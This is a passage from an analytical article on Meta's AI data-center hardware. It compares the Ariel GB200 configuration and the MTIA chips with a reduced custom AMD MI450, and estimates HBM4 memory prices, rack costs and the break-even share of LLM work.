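| CPU memory | 17.3TB | 34.6TB |
| Accelerator memory | 13.4TB | 13.4TB |
| Racks of computing equipment | 1 | 2 |

Ma and colleagues say Meta did this for its recommendation systems, which could use the extra CPUs for processing and the extra CPU memory for embedding tables. *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, an earlier SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), gave the same explanation three months before Meta announced Catalina.

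Meta's public explanation is broader. In its October 2024 announcement, Meta emphasized modularity and flexibility, and introduced the rack after discussing the training of Llama 3.1, an LLM. Arnold and Bowman's slides do not mention recommendation models. Mujtaba reports in *Meta’s Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA’s Blackwell GB200 NVL72* that Meta said in the accompanying talk that the second rack provided more CPUs and memory, and that the cooling equipment let Meta install the system in existing data centers. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's account but does not confirm that the recommendation teams drove the decision.

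Meta's ads business had already used hardware with one CPU per accelerator. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining MTIA*, describes Andromeda, which narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand before other models rank them. When Meta unveiled Andromeda in December 2024, it ran on MTIA chips and on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which pairs one CPU with one accelerator. Meta reported an 8% gain in ad quality on selected segments, but it had also made the models far larger, so the gain doesn't show how much the extra CPU capacity helped. However, Patel and colleagues report that most customers who evaluated Grace Hopper found one CPU per accelerator too expensive.

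### What Ariel cost

Ma and colleagues calculate that Ariel's total cost of ownership was 14% higher than the standard single-rack GB200's. They understand that Meta used Ariel for its entire GB200 fleet, so its LLM teams also received the extra CPUs and memory but had little use for them. They say this decision cost Meta billions of dollars. If the 14% premium came to $2 billion, equivalent standard systems would have cost about $14 billion. These are outside estimates, and Meta does not appear to have published its own.

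The 14% also combines the costs of the additional CPUs and the two-rack layout. According to Patel and colleagues, splitting even the standard boards across two racks doubles the number of switch chips from 18 to 36, adds 162 expensive cables between the racks and uses about 10 kilowatts more power. They still expected most GB200 customers to choose two racks, because few data centers could power and cool a single rack drawing about 120 kilowatts.

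Meta may have faced the same constraint. Arnold and Bowman list a limit of 93.5 kilowatts for each Catalina rack, too little for the standard single-rack system, although Meta had announced a limit of 140 kilowatts in 2024. If Meta's buildings required two racks whichever board it used, part of the 14% was due to the buildings, and the standard board would not have eliminated that part.

Ma and colleagues give another reason for the two racks. Meta's engineers worried that the copper backplane connecting all 72 accelerators in a single rack would be unreliable. The backplane caused problems at first but improved, while the cables between Meta's racks were harder to manage than its engineers had expected. On this account, Meta's choice was reasonable but turned out badly. Data also had to pass through an extra switch to reach the other rack, but Patel and colleagues thought the added delay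 would be unnoticeable in training and minor in most inference.

Ariel could still have been worthwhile for recommendation. To justify a 14% higher cost, the fleet would have to do 14% more useful work. If half of that work was recommendation and the other half gained nothing, the recommendation models would have to run 28% faster. Neither Meta nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published a measurement of the speedup, so there is stronger evidence that Ariel suited LLMs badly than that it was a mistake overall.

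Meta returned to the normal configuration for the GB300, the next version of Nvidia's system. This may have been an admission that Ariel had failed, but Ma and colleagues say that the two-rack layout disappeared with the GB300, so Meta would have needed a new design to keep one CPU per accelerator.

Meta is also adding CPUs by buying Nvidia's Grace chips on their own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production*. Separate CPU servers are easier to reassign, but they are less suited to work that constantly exchanges data with an accelerator, because they lack the GB200 board's fast direct link between the CPU and accelerators.

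### MTIA 300 and its successors

Rijo, citing Reuters, writes that Meta scrapped an early design for its own chip in 2022 because it missed internal targets, then ordered Nvidia accelerators and redesigned several data centers for them.

The next two designs, now called MTIA 100 and MTIA 200, were much more successful. They ran trained recommendation models and used low-power memory instead of HBM, because the models' large embedding tables needed capacity more than very high bandwidth. MTIA 200 has up to 128GB of this memory and a power limit of 90 watts. According to Meta, it reached production in 16 data-center regions less than nine months after the first chips came back from the factory.

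By March 2026, Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips to run models for ads and other content (Meta, 2026). It called them much more cost-efficient than general-purpose chips for their intended work. Meta has an interest in saying so, but it probably would not have installed so many if they performed poorly.

MTIA 300 is Meta's first in-house chip optimized for training recommendation models. In March, it was the only one of Meta's four newest designs in production, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026). The table compares The Decoder's figures for those four designs with the estimates for the custom MI450. Compute is the peak for 8-bit numbers (MX8 or FP8).

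| Chip | Main purpose | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Compute | Memory per petaflop | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Recommendation training | 216GB | 6.1 TB/s | 1.2 petaflops | 180GB | 800 W |
| MTIA 400 | General | 288GB | 9.2 TB/s | 6 petaflops | 48GB | 1,200 W |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | 288GB | 18.4 TB/s | 7 petaflops | 41GB | 1,400 W |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | 384–512GB | 27.6 TB/s | 10 petaflops | 38–51GB | 1,700 W |
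| Custom MI450 | Recommendation, according to SemiAnalysis | 144GB | 11.7 TB/s | 10.1 petaflops | 14GB | Not published |

Per petaflop, MTIA 300 has about 13 times as much memory as the custom MI450 and more than four times the memory bandwidth. Meta's engineers designed it specifically for recommendation training and gave it a lot of memory and relatively little compute, which is evidence against the idea that recommendation work in general needs little accelerator memory. The comparison is rough because training also uses wider number formats than the 8-bit ones in the table.

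The engineers also gave MTIA 300 unusually strong networking. Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) write in *MTIA 300* that embedding tables can contain more than 99% of a recommendation model's parameters, and that exchanging data between accelerators limits training speed more than arithmetic does. On a GPU, the same cores handle computation and communication, so each slows the other. MTIA 300 has 12 network interfaces inside the package and 16 separate "message engines" to manage the exchanges. These exchanges slowed large calculations running at the same time by less than 0.5%.

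The custom MI450 would have much less network bandwidth relative to its compute than Meta's MTIA 300. MTIA 300 can send up to 1 TB/s to other chips in its group of 16, or about 0.8 TB/s per petaflop. The custom MI450 would have only about 0.2 TB/s per petaflop, even with standard Helios links.

Meta's later chips move toward generative AI. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) says the company developed MTIA 400 from the 300 as demand for generative AI surged, and that the 400 can still run recommendation models. MTIA 450 and 500 can run them too, and Meta plans to deploy both in 2027. In July, Stanciuc's *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (2026) reported that, according to Reuters's anonymous sources, one of the in-house chips would enter production in September. Meta declined to comment on the details. In September, The News International's *Meta to deploy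 custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) reported that Meta was testing the 450, known internally as Arke.

### Why Meta buys AMD chips as well

Meta often uses several suppliers for the same kind of work. Zhang and colleagues write that mixing Nvidia, AMD and MTIA hardware makes Meta's supply more resilient and lets the company choose the cheapest option as the market changes. Rijo reports that Meta told investors in January 2026 that it had extended Andromeda to run on all three. Meta has not published how it divides ad work among them, so the share that runs on MTIA is unknown.

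Zhang and colleagues report that Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD accelerators for inference and uses tens of thousands of MI350X accelerators for training. More than 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by resource use, are AMD-compatible.

General-purpose accelerators also have an advantage in training. Zhang and colleagues explain that engineers train many more trial versions of a model than they deploy, so they cannot tune the software for each one and need hardware that runs new designs well without much adjustment. Rijo notes that Meta's November 2025 description of how it trains GEM, its largest ads model, mentions GPUs but not MTIA.

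Some of Meta's newer models may also need more arithmetic than MTIA 300 can provide economically. Matching the peak compute of one custom MI450 would take more than eight MTIA 300 chips, which would draw about 6,700 watts. Meta could sensibly use its own chip for models dominated by embedding tables and AMD's for models that do more computation on long user histories, but it has not said it plans to.

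Relying entirely on MTIA would be risky too. Ma and colleagues report that Meta canceled Olympus, a planned in-house chip using technology from the startup Rivos, partly because its software was far from ready. Meta does not expect to finish designing Phoebe, another Rivos-based chip, until 2028. The published MTIA plans for 2027 include no dedicated successor to the MTIA 300 for recommendation training, a gap AMD could fill.

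This explains why Meta would buy AMD accelerators, but not why it would want a smaller version. The standard MI455X would diversify Meta's supply just as well and be easier to use for other work. The argument for a smaller version still depends on the CPU ratio and the price.

### How far these cases apply to the custom MI450

Ariel is the closest precedent because SemiAnalysis says Meta wanted more CPU power per unit of accelerator compute in both designs. Meta added CPUs to get this in Ariel, whereas the custom MI450 would remove accelerator hardware. The table assumes that Meta keeps the standard Helios tray and 72 accelerators per rack.

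| Compared with the standard 72-accelerator system | Ariel | Custom MI450 |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | Twice as many | Same |
| CPU memory | Twice as much | Same |
| Accelerator compute | Same | Half |
| Accelerator memory | Same | One-third |

An LLM team that received Ariel had an unnecessarily expensive system, but it still had 72 full accelerators and could hold the same models as the standard version. A team that received the custom MI450 would have a less capable system, even if Meta paid less for it. Ariel's 14% cost premium is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the AMD chip, and assigning that chip to the wrong work could have more serious consequences.

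SemiAnalysis's record on Meta's earlier servers also affects how much weight to give its claim that most of Meta's current AMD orders are for the custom chip. In 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis correctly described Ariel's hardware but expected most of Meta's GB200 systems to use the standard board, with Ariel reserved for the largest recommendation jobs. By 2026, SemiAnalysis believed that the whole fleet was Ariel. Either the forecast was wrong or Meta changed its plans, and either could happen with the AMD orders too.

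MTIA's record suggests that specialized recommendation hardware can work well for Meta but can also become outdated quickly. In *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years*, Meta acknowledges that a chip often reaches production two years after its designers predict its workloads, which may have changed substantially by then. Meta tries to reduce this risk by releasing a new MTIA design about every six months. Reusing AMD's existing dies should also have shortened development of the custom MI450, but Meta reportedly settled on the chip's configuration before TBD Lab had a say.

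Meta would find it harder to correct a mistake with the custom MI400 than with Ariel. Ariel used ordinary Nvidia accelerators and left one off each board, so Meta could return to the standard system in its next purchase. AMD's changes are inside the package, so once AMD has joined the dies and memory stacks, Meta cannot add the missing compute dies or replace the shorter stacks with taller ones.

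Meta has more room to change the order before then. The custom chip appears to use the same compute dies as the MI455X, so AMD could put unpackaged dies into standard chips, though it would still need more memory and enough packaging capacity for the larger design. The practical deadline for changing each batch is therefore before AMD packages the chips, well before the racks reach Meta's data centers.

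## Whether the smaller chip saves money

A custom MI450 should cost much less to make than a standard MI455X, but Meta may need two custom chips to do the same work. Neither AMD nor Meta has published a price, so any estimate has to combine reported memory prices with outsiders' figures for a Helios rack.

### What HBM4 costs

Press reports put the 2026 price of a 36GB stack of HBM4, the 12-Hi kind in the MI455X, at roughly $500 to $700. Samsung's customers were reportedly paying about $500 (Notebookcheck, *Samsung ships priciest AI memory Nvidia ever ordered*). SamMobile (2026) reported in February that Samsung was seeking about $700. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites the Korea Economic Daily for a price of $600, a reasonable middle figure.

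Memory will probably cost much more in 2027. Han (2026) reported in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that industry sources thought prices could more than double, and Hart gives $1,300 for the same 36GB stack. That 121% rise matches a forecast from the market research firm TrendForce, but TrendForce's number is an average for all HBM. The average goes up partly because buyers are moving to newer, more expensive generations, so the price of HBM4 alone might rise less.

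Still, $1,300 fits what suppliers are asking. 董 reports in *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍，押注AI算力军备竞赛重塑定价权* that Samsung's opening quote for 2027 was in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit, or about $1,300 to $1,400 per stack. In *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*, 권 (2026) gives TrendForce's 2027 range for HBM4 as $3 to $5 per gigabit, or $860 to $1,440 per stack.

AMD may be at the top of that range. *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports that the investment bank Cantor talked to memory suppliers at a trade show in August and concluded that SK Hynix was charging AMD about $40 per gigabyte, Broadcom $36 and Nvidia $32. At $40, a 36GB stack costs $1,440. Cantor was discussing next year's supply, so this is probably a 2027 price, and Cantor based it on conversations rather than contracts.

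The 2027 prices matter more for Meta's order. Suppliers sell most HBM under annual contracts, and Meta had installed only its first Helios systems by late October 2026. Most systems in the first gigawatt will probably contain memory that AMD bought at the higher prices.

No public source appears to give a separate price for 8-Hi stacks. If the price per gigabyte is the same, a 24GB stack costs two-thirds as much as a 36GB one, or $400 in 2026. It could cost somewhat more, because every stack needs a logic die at the bottom, and 권 notes that SK Hynix now uses TSMC's advanced processes for that die. But a shorter stack also has fewer layers that can go wrong in assembly.

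AMD may also have to compete with Nvidia for 8-Hi stacks. 박 reports that Nvidia is favoring them over 12-Hi stacks for its upcoming Rubin Ultra because HBM is in short supply.

### Savings per chip

The custom chip has 288GB less memory than the MI455X. The table assumes that 8-Hi and 12-Hi memory cost the same per gigabyte.

| Price of a 36GB stack | Source | Memory in an MI455X | Memory in a custom MI450 | Saving per chip |
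|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (2026) | Notebookcheck | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $600 (2026) | Hart | $7,200 | $2,400 | $4,800 |
| $700 (2026) | SamMobile | $8,400 | $2,800 | $5,600 |
| $1,300 (2027) | Hart | $15,600 | $5,200 | $10,400 |
| $1,440 (probably 2027) | Cantor, via 박 | $17,280 | $5,760 | $11,520 |

An error in the 8-Hi price would not change the result much. Even if an 8-Hi stack cost $600, the same as a 12-Hi stack, AMD would save $3,600 per chip because it would need half as many stacks.

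AMD also saves four compute dies, probably one of the two base dies, and a lot of packaging. Shan and colleagues describe the MI455X as the largest module shipping in CoWoS-L, TSMC's method of joining dies and memory in one package. A smaller module uses less material, and an assembly fault ruins fewer expensive parts. No published report gives a figure for these savings, but they could easily exceed the saving on memory because the compute dies are made on TSMC's newest process.

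The scarcity of HBM is another reason for Meta to want less memory per chip. The 432GB in one MI455X is enough for three custom chips, which together have 50% more compute than the MI455X. If HBM supply limits how many accelerators AMD can build, Meta could get more computing power, and perhaps sooner, by choosing the smaller chip.

### Savings per unit of compute

The saving shrinks if Meta needs as much compute as one MI455X provides. Two custom packages match its eight compute dies and have 288GB of memory between them, so Meta saves only 144GB. That memory is worth $2,400 at the $600 price and $5,200 at the $1,300 price.

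However, Meta needs an extra rack position for every MI455X it replaces. Shan and colleagues estimate that the copper backplane and internal cables for the scale-up network cost $68,928 per rack, or about $960 per accelerator. They put the network between racks at about $8,000 per accelerator in a large cluster. Meta could avoid most of that second cost by giving each custom chip half the usual bandwidth to other racks.

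| For each MI455X replaced by two custom chips | At 2026 memory prices | At 2027 memory prices |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on HBM4 | $2,400 | $5,200 |
| Extra backplane and cables | –$960 | –$960 |
| Extra network between racks | $0 to –$8,000 | $0 to –$8,000 |
| Balance | +$1,440 to –$6,560 | +$4,240 to –$3,760 |

The balance leaves out the other hardware that comes with the extra rack position: a quarter of a Venice CPU, about 250GB of server memory, part of a circuit board, and a share of the scale-up switches. If the custom chip keeps its full-speed links, it may also need both of the I/O dies in the standard package, so Meta would pay for four of them instead of two. These added costs could turn even the favorable cases into losses.

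The custom chips would also increase power costs. Two custom racks would draw about 310 kilowatts, based on the earlier estimate, compared with 245 for the standard rack they replace. At full load and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 65 kilowatts would cost about $46,000 a year, or $230,000 over five years. Tom's Hardware expects the custom chips to use significantly less power on recommendation work, which is likely per chip but not per unit of compute.

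The recommendation teams reportedly wanted the extra CPUs, so these aren't purely waste, and the custom rack should be compared with other ways of getting them. AMD could presumably have put a second CPU in each of Meta's trays, as Nvidia does in its own. If that raised the cost of a Helios rack by 14%, which is SemiAnalysis's estimate for Ariel, a custom rack would have to cost less than 57% of a standard one to be the cheaper way to reach the same ratio.

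### What a Helios rack costs

Most reports price a standard Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. eWeek's *AMD Takes On Nvidia With Helios AI Platform* attributes the estimate to Futurum Group, a technology research firm. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, and Digital Citizen's *AMD Helios AI Racks Could Cost Up to $5.5 Million* give the same range, so they probably aren't separate evidence. Digital Citizen prices Nvidia's Rubin rack at $3.5 million to $4 million and says that large customers negotiate their own prices. In 2025, TechRadar's headline *A secret AMD Christmas tree?* put Helios at $3 million.

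At Futurum's price, the roughly 4,000 racks in a gigawatt would cost $20 billion to $22 billion. This fits Jean Hu's "double digit billions" per gigawatt, but a much lower price would fit too.

There are two reasons to suspect Meta's price is lower. The first is that AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) claims up to 30% more inference tokens per dollar than the competition, while AMD's October test showed up to 30% more tokens per accelerator than Nvidia's published result. If both claims describe similar work, AMD's and Nvidia's racks must cost about the same, because at a 40% premium AMD's would produce about 7% fewer tokens per dollar. The second is that SemiAnalysis's estimate of the warrant's value implies about $15 billion per gigawatt, or $3.7 million per rack.

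At $5.25 million per rack, the middle of Futurum's range, each accelerator and its share of the rack costs about $73,000. The $4,800 memory saving is less than 7% of that. If AMD passed on only this saving, Meta's rack would cost 93% as much as a standard one and deliver half the compute. At the 2027 memory price, it would still cost about 86% as much.

AMD would have to cut the price much further for Meta to break even on compute. Suppose it halves the price of each accelerator and everything else in the rack costs the same:

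| Share of the standard rack's price that is not accelerators | Price of the custom rack | Relative to the standard rack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.9 million | 55% |
| 20% | $3.2 million | 60% |
| 30% | $3.4 million | 65% |

The 10% case seems optimistic because it leaves only $525,000 for 18 CPUs, 18TB of server memory, the network cards, 12 switches and their cables, and the cooling. Including $8,000 per accelerator for the network between racks raises the ratio from 55% to about 59%, although the rack price may already include some of that money.

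Meta is also an unusually large customer with a warrant that works as a rebate, so its net price may have little to do with AMD's costs. It could have negotiated a price low enough to make the chip a bargain, but nothing published shows that it did.

### The "tens of millions" estimate

Tom's Hardware wrote that Meta could save "tens of millions of dollars" with the smaller chip, without showing a calculation. The figure is far too low if it refers to the first gigawatt and Meta buys one custom chip in place of each standard one. Assume that:

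- a gigawatt of standard racks holds about 290,000 accelerators, ignoring cooling outside the rack
- AMD saves $4,800 on memory per chip, at 2026 prices
- AMD passes on that saving and nothing else.

Meta would then save about $1.4 billion, or $3 billion at 2027 prices, and any discount for the missing compute dies would add to the saving. A saving of $50 million over 290,000 chips is about $170 per chip, less than a third of the price of one memory stack. A saving in the "tens of millions" would fit an order of several thousand chips, perhaps up to 20,000.

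The estimate could also be too high. If Meta bought 580,000 custom chips to match the compute of 290,000 standard ones, it would save about $700 million on memory at 2026 prices but spend $280 million more on backplanes and cables. The network between racks could cost up to $2.3 billion more. The result would range from a net saving of $400 million to a net extra cost of $1.9 billion, before paying for the additional CPUs and boards.

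### The price of flexibility

The right calculation depends on what limits Meta's recommendation models. If the CPUs are the bottleneck, a custom chip might do nearly as much work as an MI455X, and Meta could replace each MI455X with one custom chip. If the accelerators' compute or bandwidth is the bottleneck, the custom chip would do about half as much work, and Meta would need two. If a model runs short of memory, the custom chip could do less than half as much.

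The choice also depends on how long the chips stay on recommendation work. Let *r* be the custom chip's output on recommendation relative to a standard chip's, *g* its relative output on LLMs, and *k* its relative cost, including its share of the rack and network. If Meta spends a share *p* of the chip's working life on LLMs, the custom chip does more work per dollar when:

(1 – *p*)*r* + *pg* > *k*

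When *r* is larger than *g*, this is the same as:

*p* < (*r* – *k*) / (*r* – *g*)

For a hypothetical chip with *r* = 0.6, *g* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.55, the break-even share is 0.05 / 0.2, or 25%. If the chips last five years, Meta could use them for LLM work for up to the last 15 months without the standard version becoming the better purchase.

The possible gain in this example is much smaller than the possible loss. If the chips run only recommendation models, each unit of work costs about 8% less than on standard hardware (0.55 / 0.6). If they run only LLMs, each unit costs 38% more (0.55 / 0.4).

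Small changes in the assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| *r* | *g* | *k* | Break-even share of LLM work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | None: the custom chip loses even on recommendation |

The earlier performance estimates put *g* between about 0.15, when a model barely fits on a few chips, and 0.49, when Meta spreads it over a full rack with fast links. The more important unknown is *r*. A team that measured *r* at 0.8 on its own models would have had a good reason to order the chip, but one that measured 0.5 would have had none unless the chip was less than half the price of the standard one.

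Because the formula is linear in *p*, Meta can use the expected value of *p* when it isn't sure of its plans. Suppose it sees an even chance of keeping the chips on recommendation for all five years or moving them to LLMs after three. The expected share of time on LLMs is then 20%, and the custom chip still saves a little money. If the move would come after two years, the expected share is 30% and the custom chip costs more.

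The formula treats an hour of a standard chip's time as equally valuable on either kind of work. If Meta is badly short of LLM capacity when it reassigns the chips, the loss is larger than the formula's estimate. The formula also holds *r* constant, although newer recommendation models could need more memory and make the custom chip less useful over time.

### Where Meta's demand is heading

Meta's need for LLM computing has grown quickly since it signed the AMD agreement. In September 2026 it launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can browse the web, handle email and book travel. *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* (孙, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in about six weeks, and around a quarter of them use it every day. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta has not launched Muse worldwide partly because of how much computing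 it needs.

Meta wants to serve more than a billion people within a few years, and it plans to cut the computing cost per unit of service to less than a tenth within one year. If it cuts that cost to just a tenth and each person uses Muse as much as now, a hundredfold increase in users would still require ten times as much computing.

One of Meta's methods for cutting the cost is to run Muse on hardware that would otherwise be idle at quiet times. This works less well on a chip that runs LLMs badly. In the example above, six hours of LLM work a day takes up 25% of the chip's life, which is enough to cancel the saving. Meta could train recommendation models in those hours instead, but then it would need other hardware for Muse.

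孙 reports that Muse also uses AMD's EPYC CPUs to run its browsers, code and tools. The custom rack has a higher CPU ratio, so it might suit some of this work better than its LLM performance suggests.

Meta's plan to sell computing capacity also favors the standard chip, which would be easier to rent out if Meta had more accelerators than it needed.

A gigawatt of Helios racks at Futurum's price would cost about 15% of Meta's capital spending for 2026, which EconoTimes reports is forecast at $135 billion to $145 billion. Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter and had negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion, according to 孙. In October it announced plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares. A company short of cash has more reason to want a cheaper chip, but it is also less able to afford a replacement if it can't use that chip.

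Advertising still supplies nearly all of Meta's revenue and so pays for most of this expansion. Better recommendations keep people on its services longer and make its ads more effective, so a small improvement in them can be worth more than a large amount of LLM capacity that does not yet earn much. The recommendation teams therefore have a strong claim on new hardware, even when the rest of the company is short of it.

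Recommendation work can also keep growing while its share of Meta's computing falls. 孙 reports that Meta expects to nearly double its total infrastructure capacity in 2026. If capacity doubled and recommendation's share fell from a hypothetical 60% to 40%, recommendation would still use a third more computing than before. Meta could then use the custom chips for recommendation until they are retired and buy other hardware for Muse.

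Finding enough suitable work for the custom chips is easier with a small order than a large one. By the earlier power estimate, a gigawatt would run about 465,000 of them, on top of the hundreds of thousands of AMD accelerators Meta already has. Recommendation workloads might use that many more over several years, but Meta would have to find enough of this work before newer chips made the custom ones obsolete.
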